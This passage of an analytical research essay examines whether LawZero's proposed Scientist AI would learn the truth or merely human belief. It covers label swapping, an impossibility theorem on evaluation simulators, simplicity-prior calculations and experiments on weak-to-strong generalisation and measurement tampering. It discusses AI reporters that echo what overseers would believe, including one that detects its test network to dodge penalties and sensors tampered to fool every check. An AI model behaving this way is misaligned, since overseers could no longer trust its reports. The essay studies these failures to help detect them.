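Statisticians know this ambiguity well. Allman and colleagues note that relabelling the classes in a model with discrete hidden variables doesn't change the distribution of the observations, and they call this "label swapping". There are *r*! ways to order *r* classes, so at least *r*! sets of parameters always fit equally well. Truth and belief have four possible combinations, which can be labelled in 4! = 24 ways, although one combination never occurs in the example. One relabelling exchanges the names of the two variables. It turns "stolen, but believed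 present" into "present, but believed stolen" and doesn't change the combinations in which truth and belief agree.

Theorems about what data can determine therefore make an exception for which hidden label is which. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) defines *generic identifiability up to label swapping* to mean that, for almost all parameter values, the observed distribution determines the parameters except for a permutation of the hidden labels. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) proves a result with the same exception. Its model is more elaborate and follows people's hidden attributes over time.

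Researchers usually regard the exception as harmless. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* says that it generally doesn't reduce a model's practical usefulness, and Allman and colleagues agree, but warn that it can cause major problems in Bayesian work. The exception is harmless when a person can recognise the fitted classes and name them. The Predictor's users can't do this for a question about a sealed vault, because they would already need to know the answer to name the classes.

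When researchers want a program to assign the names, they add information from outside the fit. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts fitting from a table in which annotators nearly always give the correct label. This reflects the researchers' belief that most annotators are consistent, and it keeps the hidden labels from switching. In the vault, the same assumption would keep the system from confusing "there" with "gone", but wouldn't help it choose between truth and belief. A witness's report matches the truth in 94.1% of scenes and belief in 95%, so the assumption that reports are mostly right fits both variables, and fits belief slightly better.

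Another option is to supply some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines labels from two language models using Dawid and Skene's method, and anchors the hidden classes with 400 examples labelled by people. This is reasonable if people can label the examples correctly. But if people labelled vault scenes by watching the video, their labels would match the belief variable even in scenes with hidden thefts, and would attach the name "the diamond is there" to that variable.

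Bengio and colleagues mention a simpler case of two causal models that fit the data equally well. In one, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the other, the pounds determine the kilograms. Choosing the wrong model does little harm, since anyone who knows one figure can calculate the other. Truth and belief are not interchangeable like this, because they differ in the 1% of scenes that the owner is worried about.

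LawZero can fairly object that its variables are named with English sentences, and that semantic anchoring should keep the usual meaning of those sentences. A complete exchange of names seems unlikely in a system trained this way. The system also has to handle sentences like "the witnesses believe the diamond is there", and attaching that sentence to the variable behind the weight sensors would be odd.

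A less drastic mistake would have the same result. The model could attach both sentences to the belief variable and give the variable behind the sensors a technical description, such as "the load on the pedestal is normal", or no English name. It would still contain both variables, predict all the records equally well, and answer 97%.

Semantic anchoring also ties the factual statement to both what people believe and the truth. The statement shares its words with the reports that assert it, and in the vault example those reports depend on what people believe. Its links to statements about weight and sensor readings tie it to the truth. In a dataset made mostly of testimony, there are many more links to belief than to the truth.

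Assumption 4.10 is thus probably right about which variables a good model will contain, at least for facts that leave several independent traces. But it doesn't establish which of those variables a sentence in factual syntax refers to, and a better fit to the same records won't either. LawZero needs records that connect the name to the fact in some other way, and verified statements are its main candidate.

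## Whether verified facts fix the meaning of "true" where nobody can check

Anyone can check whether a program sorts a list of numbers correctly by running it. Bengio and colleagues would record the outputs of such programs in factual syntax, along with proofs and measurements. They expect the Predictor to learn from these records what factual syntax means, and to apply that meaning to statements nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues have proved that training on correct answers cannot guarantee this kind of generalization.

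### The impossibility theorem

The proof uses a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables joined by arrows that show what affects what. One variable is the system's answer, and the arrows into it show what information the system has when it answers. Another is the training score.

In the code example, an engineer judges whether a piece of code is correct, and the system scores 1 if its answer matches her verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The correctness of the code affects her verdict as long as she can tell whether the code works. But correctness doesn't affect the score directly, because developers can't score an answer against a fact they don't observe.

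The diagram also represents changes of circumstance, such as a move from everyday code to code written to hide a flaw. Friedl and colleagues call a system *robustly capable* on a range of circumstances if it gives the highest-scoring answers possible in all of them. An honest system gives the answer that is most probable according to its own model of the world, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer the engineer would think most probable.

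By Theorem 5.1, if an engineer makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system can see, her most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose she approves 90% of the snippets that contain a certain overflow error. A system that recognises the error will match her label 90% of the time if it answers "correct" and 10% of the time if it answers "incorrect". Random mistakes aren't learnable, because if she mislabels 5% of all snippets with no pattern, the true answer is still the best guess at her label.

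The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper, to show that the simulator has the information to give better answers than it does. They showed that a system whose answers are close to the best possible in all circumstances must have a model close to the true causal structure. The result holds for almost all environments where the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer affects nothing except the score.

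Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training. The proof has three steps:

1. On the training code, her verdict is always right, so the answers that score best for being true also score best for agreeing with her.
2. On some other code she would be wrong, and there a score for truth and a score for agreement favour different answers.
3. A system that gives her verdict everywhere is therefore optimal on all the training code. If training may return any system that is optimal there, it may return this one.

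The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption in the last step, which Friedl and colleagues call *indifference*. A training strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem shows that such training could produce the simulator, but not whether it would do so in half of all training runs or in one out of a billion.

### Whether Scientist AI escapes the theorem

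Friedl and colleagues say in one sentence, citing the 2025 proposal, that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, but they don't work through the design. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both the impossibility paper and LawZero's July 2026 paper, so the claim does not come from a rival group.

The July paper offers a reply in Requirement 3.34, which calls for an error score with exactly one minimum, the posterior. A score based on the engineer's labels covers only the answers she has labelled, so two systems that agree on those and differ elsewhere get the same score. The posterior gives a probability for every query the Predictor may receive, including whether the diamond is in the sealed vault. A Predictor that returns 3% for that query and one that returns 97% can't both match it. Ideal training would therefore distinguish between them, and Theorem 5.2 would not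 apply.

However, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so nobody at LawZero knows whether its probability for the diamond is nearer 3% or 97%. Indifference depends on what the developers know, so training may still return either Predictor in that sense. Requirement 3.34 shifts the developers' uncertainty from which system training will return to what the posterior contains.

The theorem also doesn't cover ambiguity about what a sentence refers to, which is the problem that matters most for Scientist AI. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They list such ambiguity among the limits of their work. Their evaluation simulator correctly represents the question as being about the code, but gives the engineer's verdict because it has learned the wrong goal. A Predictor that approximates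 a posterior could go wrong without any such goal, if its sentence about the diamond had come to refer to the belief variable.

Their definition of honesty also concerns a system that asserts a single value, whereas the Predictor gives a probability. Statisticians can encourage honest probabilities with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect the best score if they report the probabilities they believe. But applying the rule requires knowing how the event turned out, and nobody knows what happened in the tampered vault.

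So the theorem does not prove that Scientist AI would fail. But an argument much like its central one applies to Scientist AI, because two interpretations of the factual syntax can fit every record equally well.

### The prior has to break the tie

On the *truth reading*, a statement in factual syntax stands for the truth variable, and on the *belief reading* it stands for the belief variable. Let *A* be the number of bits by which the belief reading makes the system's whole model shorter. With a simplicity prior, Bayes' rule gives

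log₂(odds of truth over belief) = −*A* + the sum of log₂(*p*/*q*) over all records,

where *p* is the probability that the truth reading gives to a record and *q* the probability that the belief reading gives to it. If every record fits both readings equally well, the sum is zero and the prior decides alone. A Predictor that matches the posterior will then reproduce whatever the prior decided.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions, and they expect a hidden second meaning to need extra bits. Verified records support this expectation for the subjects they cover. For example, the Predictor can predict what a program will print by working through the program. If it instead treated factual syntax as meaning "what people who read the output would conclude", it would also have to model human psychology, and its predictions would be no better.

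A mixed reading could avoid the detour. It would use the truth for subjects with programs, proofs and instruments, and human judgement for everything else. Let *T*′ be the number of bits needed to extend the truth reading to the remaining subjects, *s* the number needed to connect those subjects to the model of human judgement that the system already has, and *b* the number needed to mark the boundary. The truth reading is shorter than the mixed one if

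*T*′ < *s* + *b*.

The boundary might take only about ten bits to specify, since that is enough to pick out one subject from 1,000. In the earlier invented example, *s* was 1,000 bits. The answer would then depend on *T*′, which nobody has measured. *T*′ could be close to zero if the Predictor already represents thefts in human terms, which would favour the truth. It could be millions of bits if the Predictor's concepts are unlike ours, which would favour human judgement.

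The direction also depends on the language used to measure length. Description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages can differ by as much as the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. This difference hardly matters for the total length of a very large dataset, but it can easily exceed 100 bits. The description of "diamond" is short in a language built from human concepts and long in one built from the positions of particles. LawZero's causal models use statements in natural language, which should make human concepts short to describe, but a neural network need not store its knowledge in that form.

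Networks also don't follow a simplicity prior exactly. Developers can encourage simple solutions with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or with early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail. Only experiments can show which reading of "true" such training tends to produce.

### What a counter-case is worth

Verified records can favor the truth reading over the belief reading if some of them contradict what people believed. Suppose such a record, a *counter-case*, has a probability of 0.01 under the belief reading. Encoding it then takes log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, under that reading, but almost none under the truth reading if its probability there is close to 1.

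If the belief reading starts with an advantage of 100 bits, fifteen counter-cases reduce it by 99.7 bits and a sixteenth reverses the odds. The next table applies this to the tampered vault, where the probability of theft is 97% on the truth reading and 3% on the belief reading. The Predictor takes a weighted average of the two.

| Counter-cases in the data | Weight of the truth reading | Predictor's probability of theft |
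|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.008% | 3.0% |
| 14 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| 15 | 44% | 44% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 96% |

A guardrail that blocks any plan with more than a 5% risk of theft would let the thieves through after fourteen counter-cases but stop them after fifteen.

A larger simplicity advantage takes more counter-cases to cancel. In the earlier example where human judgement was simpler by 999,000 bits, it would take about 150,000. Software could supply that many. Engineers review programs, and their verdicts enter the data as communication acts. A computer then runs the programs, and the outputs enter in factual syntax. Every program that passes review but gives a wrong output is a counter-case. This gives Scientist AI an advantage over the system in the impossibility paper, which learns about code only from the engineer's labels.

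The figure of 6.6 bits assumes that people would have been confident and wrong. If they would have been undecided, the record might have a probability of 0.5 under the belief reading, and each record would count only one bit against that reading.

The counter-cases also have to come from varied subjects. If all fifteen come from quantum optics, the belief reading can be amended to "what people would conclude, except about quantum optics". Specifying that exception takes perhaps ten bits, so the amended reading keeps most of its advantage. It is much harder to amend the reading to fit fifteen counter-cases from unrelated subjects.

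Theorem 5.1 suggests another risk, that some of the verified records may be wrong. If the program that sorts the data mistakes a popular falsehood for a verified fact, that record favours the belief reading. A system that allows for such errors might give the record a probability of 0.01 on the truth reading, so that it cancels one counter-case. In the July paper's formal model, Bengio and colleagues assume that every observed statement is true, so the system would have to accept the falsehood or take factual syntax to mean something other than the truth. Random errors do less harm because they don't favour human opinion over the truth.

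### A person with better checks

Astronomers had calculated Neptune's position before Galle saw it, and Friedl and colleagues mention that his observation corrected the calculated position by one degree. This correction counts against reading "true" as "what astronomers calculated", but it fits "what an astronomer with a telescope would conclude" as well as it fits the truth.

ARC answers counter-cases with a reporter that imitates a very thorough person, and this answer works the same way. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a reporter gets a training example wrong only when the predictor has missed something, in which case the direct reporter gets it wrong too.

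Suppose that, for Scientist AI, changing "what engineers would conclude" into "what engineers would conclude after running the program" takes 20 bits. The new reading predicts all the surprising program outputs, so they no longer count against it. If the original reading had a 100-bit advantage, the new one keeps 80 bits of it.

LawZero could reply that the truth reading needs no such amendments. If each new kind of check adds 20 bits to the other reading, five kinds would use up its 100-bit advantage. But the phrase "after every check that people know how to make" covers all of them at once, and the Predictor can learn from people's writing which checks they know.

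If a person could check everything, their conclusions would simply be the truth. The dangerous reading of "true" is what people would conclude using the best checks they actually have. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is to ask a model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This works as intended only if the model interprets "ideal evaluator" as one nobody can fool.

Better checks still reduce the risk from the dangerous reading. If the data include optical tests that expose fake diamonds, a Predictor that reports what people would conclude after such tests will identify an ordinary fake. It will fail only on deceptions that would survive every check it has learned about.

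Such failures are easy to describe in software. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a million of them per second would take about 585,000 years. Any realistic test would almost certainly miss a flaw that appears for only one pair. A mathematical proof can cover all the pairs, and factual syntax includes proofs, so verified facts in mathematics and software can cover far more cases than anyone could test, but nothing comparable exists for the location of a diamond.

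People might instead ask the AI to suggest an experiment that would expose the theft. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains why every experiment might fail. As in the worst case described in the first section, the tampering could extend to the instruments that record the result or the equipment that runs the experiment. A possible remedy is to use the same sensors and actuators as the AI, since tampering with those should also limit what the AI can do.

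A dataset can meet LawZero's Requirement 3.16 without containing anything that separates the truth reading from the belief reading in such cases. Bengio and colleagues, who cite this requirement in support of semantic anchoring, require that as the dataset grows, it comes to provide all the information about the causal model that observable variables could provide. But they count a statement as observable only if it could enter the dataset directly or follows from statements that could. A statement about a theft that no instrument will ever register meets neither condition.

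### Making every label true

Logic offers a more general reason to doubt that correct labels fix what words mean. An *interpretation* of a language specifies what each name refers to and which things each predicate applies to. Logicians call truth under an interpretation *model-theoretic truth*. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, even if some of them are false in their ordinary meaning.

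Suppose a house contains a diamond on a pedestal and an egg in a fridge, and in every labelled scene either both are in place or both are missing. If "the diamond" is interpreted as the egg and "on the pedestal" as "in the fridge", every label about the diamond is still true. If a thief later takes only the diamond, the answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is still yes under this interpretation, because the egg is in the fridge.

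A labelled scene where only one of them is missing would rule out this interpretation, and more labels would rule out others. But no set of labels can rule out an interpretation that agrees with every label and differs only in unlabelled cases.

The problem affects ARC's reporter directly, because its job is to interpret a network that already exists. If the only feedback is whether its answers match the labels, training will favour any interpretation of the network that produces matching answers. Where a label is wrong, training will favour an interpretation under which the wrong label is true. A reporter could faithfully state what the network's variables mean under such an interpretation and still mislead everyone who took its words in their ordinary sense.

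Christiano and colleagues considered training the reporter to depend on the details of the network. A direct reporter might decide whether the diamond is present by testing whether the network's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would give nonsense answers if connected to a different network. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with many networks, and training could penalise it for that. But the simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it has the expected network and giving nonsense answers if it doesn't. This check takes few bits to specify if the network has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might, however many atoms it contains.

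Scientist AI is better protected against interpretations like the one with the egg. It uses its statements to make predictions from the start of training, rather than getting them from a second system that interprets a finished network. A Predictor that confused diamonds with eggs would therefore make bad predictions about jewellers and cooks. But taking "true" to mean "believed by people" would not harm its predictions in the same way, because people's beliefs are a good guide to what they will say and do.

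### The conclusions of a careful person

Semantic anchoring is supposed to rule out the belief reading by tying each statement to its paraphrases, translations and logical implications. It can rule out a crude version, in which "true" means "people would conclude this", because that meaning breaks the rules for "not" and "and", and strict enough tests would reveal this. If people would suspend judgement about a claim, they would conclude neither the claim nor its negation, although one of them is true. People can also accept each of 1,000 independent statements because each is 99.9% likely, yet refuse to accept that all of them are true, because the probability of that is only about 37%.

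But both failures disappear if factual syntax stands for the *probability* a careful person would give. Her probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, and she correctly gives a 37% probability that all 1,000 statements are true. She gives "the diamond is on the pedestal" the same probability as its French translation, and she never gives a claim a higher probability than something it implies.

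These tests only compare answers with one another, so any coherent set of probabilities passes them all, however wrong it is about the vault. Measurements can expose the belief reading, on which "true" means "what a careful person would believe", but only in counter-cases, where the result would surprise that person.

A user could learn more by asking how probable it is both that the diamond is gone and that people with the available evidence would conclude it is there. In the two-witness example, this was true of 1% of scenes. If the Predictor uses the belief variable for both claims, they contradict each other and it has to answer zero. Records of forgeries that fooled experts until a laboratory exposed them show that zero is wrong in such cases.

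The same method can test whether a Predictor reports what people would believe after better checks, as long as the user names those checks in the question. A Predictor that took "the diamond is gone" to mean "people would find it gone after every known check" would have to answer that no theft could ever go undetected by all of them. That answer would be suspicious even if no such theft had been verified.

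A Predictor that gave a careful person's probabilities would also pass this test, because a careful person allows a small chance that a theft could escape every check. Its answers would differ from its own beliefs only when the records contained evidence of a particular theft that had escaped every check, and the careful person could not work out from them that it had happened.

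## Experiments on whether models learn the truth or the labeller's judgement

The vault's owner can't tell which kind of reporter she has, because she doesn't know the correct answers in the cases that fool her. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions that they can answer but their labellers can't. They train a model on the labellers' judgements and compare its answers with the correct ones. Nearly all of these experiments start with a model already trained on ordinary text, whereas Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch on contextualised records.

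### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for a fallible person. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to show how well it could have done. For example, if the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 90%, then the large model trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap between the small model and the copy.

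A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would recover none of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of it on a range of language tasks when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the labels. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

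The students still copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, but some students lost accuracy as training went on because they learned their teacher's mistakes. This is consistent with Friedl and colleagues' theorem that a system must copy learnable mistakes to get the best possible score on the labels. A student that scores below that can be more truthful than its labels.

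Burns and colleagues pointed out that human errors might be easier for a model to imitate than a small model's errors. GPT-4 had little practice at predicting the errors of a model like GPT-2, but a model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice at predicting human errors. The Predictor would get even more, because most of its records are things people said. So the experiment is evidence that a large network can learn the truth rather than its teacher's view when the teacher is hard to imitate, but in Scientist AI, imitating people might take almost no extra learning.

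### From easy questions to hard ones

LawZero hopes that verified records will establish what "true" means for statements that have not been verified. This resembles *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which a model learns from easy questions and then faces harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard questions.

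The usual test sets may make finding the truth look easier than it is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that these sets often contain nothing more noticeable to the model than the truth, so a method that picks up whatever is most noticeable will seem to have found the truth. They built harder sets and tried a range of methods on two sizes of the language model Llama 3.1, using versions trained only to predict text. Some methods learned from labels on an easy set of statements about which of two numbers is larger. Others used no labels and looked for answers that fit together, such as opposite answers to a claim and its denial. Many used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a truth score.

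One of the sets consists of school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt says that a character agrees with one of the solutions. The researchers picked that solution at random, so the character's opinion carried no information about which one was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. By comparison, adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

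Another set contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one label for whether each statement is correct and another for its political leaning. Every method's answers followed the political labels when the prompt was about politics. Almost every method's answers also followed them when the prompt was about whether the statements were correct, and only some combinations of many probes did better.

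These methods add the label "true" after a model has been trained, and their consistency checks are simple. The Predictor would use factual syntax from the start of training, and LawZero expects paraphrases, measurements and other records to constrain it much more tightly, so it may not fail in the same way. Still, the results show that a test set needs opinions that conflict with the facts, because otherwise a method that follows opinion can pass.

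One result supports LawZero's view that "true" can carry over from one subject to another. Canavan and colleagues tested how well different methods separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, none of the methods that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained only on comparisons between numbers scored 0.87 on the larger model (70 billion parameters) and 0.67 on the smaller one (8 billion).

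Bengio's fallback position needs a system that answers "unknown" when it should. To test whether existing methods could support this, Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics problems with claims about what is politically right, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions quite well, but every method that didn't use the correct labels for this set gave political claims scores about as confident as those for mathematics. Combining methods helped in some cases but solved none of the problems reliably. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels.

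A direct test of ELK has to separate hard questions from easy ones and truthful contexts from untruthful ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduces 12 datasets that do this. Each has a set of true labels, a set of labels with systematic errors, and a measure of each example's difficulty. The easiest quarter of the examples represents questions people can check, and the hardest quarter represents questions they can't. Researchers can then train a method on easy examples where the model's output is truthful and test it on hard ones where the output follows the systematic errors. The same design would suit the Predictor, with verified records as the easy examples.

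### When every measurement looks fine

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which tampering can fool every measurement at once, including a toy version of ARC's vault. Each example has a text, a set of measurements, and a true outcome that the detection methods do not see during training. A language model learns to predict the measurements from the text. The researchers then take examples in which every measurement indicates that all is well, and try to distinguish the genuine ones from those that result from tampering.

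Detection methods can use a trusted set of easier examples, where nobody has tampered with the measurements, as well as cases where the measurements disagree. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. So models that had only learned to predict measurements contained usable information about tampering, though these methods did not recover all of it.

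This experiment is the closest to the case ARC worries about, and it gives each side some support. A model that predicts how tampered sensors will read has to pick up at least some signs of tampering, as ARC assumed. However, extracting that knowledge took methods designed for the purpose. LawZero would not add such a method to the Predictor afterwards, because it expects to get the Predictor's knowledge by asking an ordinary factual question. A fair comparison would put these examples into contextualised records, with the measurements in factual syntax, and then ask about the outcome.

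### Learning which sources to trust

Contextualisation works only if the mark on a record changes what the system learns from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn what a mark means from how well the marked statements fit with other text.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions that said who each alias stood for and on questions whose answers gave facts about those people, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings as a tag. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

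In the second stage of training, the model saw only definitions of new aliases. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the two tags differently, yet it answered later questions better when the new definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. In the Pythia family it became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

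Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a tiny model from scratch, and in that respect this experiment is the most like LawZero's plan. The aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and each question was whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically clear, so a network can learn that one kind of mark deserves more trust even if it has never read ordinary text.

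The model did not always generalise well from what it had learned. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain why. In tests that asked for the name, the effect disappeared when the definition gave the person before the alias.

A trusted tag can make a model more likely to accept a false statement. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added exceptions so that each tag was correct for only 95% of its aliases. The model then learned false definitions that had the reliable tag better than true definitions that had the unreliable one, even though it had also seen answers that contradicted the false definitions. If LawZero's sorting program put a popular falsehood into factual syntax, the Predictor might likewise give the label more weight than the rest of its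 data.

The model learned to trust whatever agreed with the answers in its training text. Those answers were consistent with historical facts about a person, but the experiment has no cases where the facts and the prevailing opinion differ, so the model could have learned that the reliable tag means either "this is true" or "this fits what the other documents say". Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could seem reliable to a model if enough other text agreed with them.

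### Believing what the text calls false

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on documents that presented a claim and also said it was false. All the models they tested, including GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, came to believe the claim anyway. Labelling claims as fictional had the same result.

One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal in the 100 metres. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news article on the study, reports that models trained on documents denying this claim still used it in their reasoning. When asked who would win a race between Sheeran and someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds, they answered that Sheeran would win easily. Neither repeating the denials many times nor attributing the documents to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy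 website, removed the belief. When the documents also gave the correct fact, such as that Noah Lyles had won, the models still expressed the false belief 39.9% of the time on average across six claims.

The unreliable-source result matters most for Scientist AI. The models still believed claims that came with a note about who made them, and communication acts rely on the same kind of note.

Models trained on text that said a claim was false fit the text easily, but tended to learn the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues attribute this effect to an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of training to prefer some solutions over others that also fit the data. They found that a model can learn a solution that includes the denial, but that this solution is unstable and further training undoes it.

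The Predictor's training would remove one likely cause. Training a language model on a document makes each word of it more likely, so even a document that denies Sheeran's victory trains the model to write about Sheeran winning. The Predictor instead gives one probability to a whole record. As in the flat-Earth example, the record of a claim should not raise the probability of the claim if its author would have written it whether or not it was true.

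That calculation treats the probability of the claim and the probability of the record as separate, but in a neural network the same parameters help to compute both, and the two strings share nearly all their words. Training that makes "The website stated that Sheeran won" more probable could therefore also make "Sheeran won" more probable. Requirement 4.6 should counter this, since the network also has to use the claim's probability to explain the record, but nobody knows whether the correction would be strong enough.

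Some evidence suggests that the wording of the attribution matters. On LessWrong, gabeorosan reports informal fine-tuning experiments in which models mostly ignored the sentence "The document below is false". Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert call it false, significantly reduced belief. gabeorosan suggests that models respond better to forms that are common in ordinary text. If so, a model trained from scratch on millions of communication acts might handle attribution much better than one given an unusual warning during fine-tuning. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Negation Neglect* similarly suggests that a model might learn to treat denials differently if its original training had included many things labelled "fake news".

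LawZero could test this fairly cheaply by fine-tuning two copies of an existing language model. The first would train on the Sheeran documents as ordinary text with attributions, and the second on the same claims as communication acts, with each claim's truth as a latent variable. If the second copy believed the claims as often as the first, contextualisation would have failed at one of its basic tasks, at least for a model that had already learned from ordinary text.

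### Keeping belief apart from fact

Even without new training, models confuse what someone believes with what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact*, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In some, a user says she believes something and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not her belief is correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

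The models' mistake was to answer questions about belief according to the facts. A human simulator confuses the two in the opposite direction, by answering questions about the facts according to what people believe. Newer models were 95% accurate when the false belief belonged to a third person, but only 62.6% accurate when it was the user's own. Communication acts are records about third parties, so the higher figure is more relevant, though a model that correctly reports what somebody believes may still not give its own view when asked about the facts.

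Another experiment examines the connection between a statement and its speaker's belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. Philosophers call this *Moore's paradox*. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) made sentences of this kind from 200 propositions and asked 12 language models, eleven with public weights and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether what the speaker said made sense. The models generally accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

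It is odd to state something and add that you don't believe it, but not if you are only reading aloud. In one test, a pupil named Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. Reading aloud made the models more willing to accept the sentence, by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the changes were 6 and 15 points respectively. Most of the models therefore responded to whether Robin was making a claim or reciting one.

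Scientist AI needs this distinction, because a sentence read from a worksheet is poor evidence of what the reader thinks. But Zheng and colleagues found that the models did not draw it by reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model what it would say in various situations, and separately asked which situations a speaker might be in if she said each thing, and the answers often didn't match. When a speaker had evidence that something was true but didn't believe it, the models put in her place would only deny it. Yet when given the paradoxical sentence, they answered that she could have said it. Reasoning made such mismatches more common, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89% of the time, which suggests they were recalling a rule about the paradox.

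Researchers could put the same two questions to a Predictor and check them with Bayes' rule. Suppose it says that a witness believes the diamond is there with probability 0.9, and that she would say so with probability 0.95 if she believed it and 0.05 if she didn't. Once she has said so, the probability that she believes it should be

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.994.

If the Predictor answered 0.8, it would not be using its own account of how the witness speaks, which would be a serious problem for a system meant to infer hidden facts from what people say. An answer consistent with that account would show only that the Predictor has a coherent model of the witness, which a human simulator would have too.

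### The tests LawZero proposes

LawZero does not appear to have published results from the tests that Bengio and colleagues suggest for a Scientist AI. The next table applies those tests to a Predictor that gives the probability a careful person would give. In the vault example, that person has seen only the video of a perfect fake and gives a 97% probability that the diamond is there.

| Test | Example | What this human simulator does | Does it pass? |
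|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the Explainer's proposals | Why did the guard write that the diamond is there? | Includes "the diamond is there" among the explanations | Yes |
| Minimal pairs, which differ only in syntax | "The diamond is there" and "The guard wrote that the diamond is there" | Gives different probabilities when the guard is careless or hasn't written anything | Yes |
| Paraphrase and translation | The same claim in French | Gives 97% again | Yes |
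| Contradiction and entailment | "The diamond is not there" and "Something is there" | Gives 3% and at least 97% | Yes |
| Transfer to subjects known mostly from testimony | A past theft that everybody now knows about | Gives the accepted answer | Yes, unless the accepted answer is wrong |

The tests would still be worth running, because existing models fail simpler ones. The harder tests would detect a Predictor that believed every attributed claim, as the models in *Negation Neglect* did, or one that misunderstood a statement once it was translated.

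The researchers could test for a human simulator by choosing transfer cases where the people in the records were wrong. Suppose the records contain 1,000 computer programs and engineers' approvals of all of them, but 50 of the programs have a flaw the engineers missed. The researchers run the programs but keep the outputs out of the training data. They include many verified records about other subjects, so the Predictor has to transfer factual syntax to software.

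The researchers then ask in factual syntax whether each program works. If the Predictor can detect the flaws in 30 of the 50 faulty programs and its answers reflect this, it will give those 30 a low probability of working. A human simulator might give all 1,000 programs a probability of 95%. Those answers would be perfectly calibrated, because 950 of the programs work, so a calibration test alone would not detect the simulator.

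A Predictor that missed the flaws would also give 95%. To rule this out, the researchers could ask what a program prints for a particular input. If the Predictor correctly gives an output that breaks the program's specification, and still labels the program as working, it has the information needed for a better answer. This is ARC's test for knowledge that a model isn't reporting, applied to a case where the researchers can check every step.

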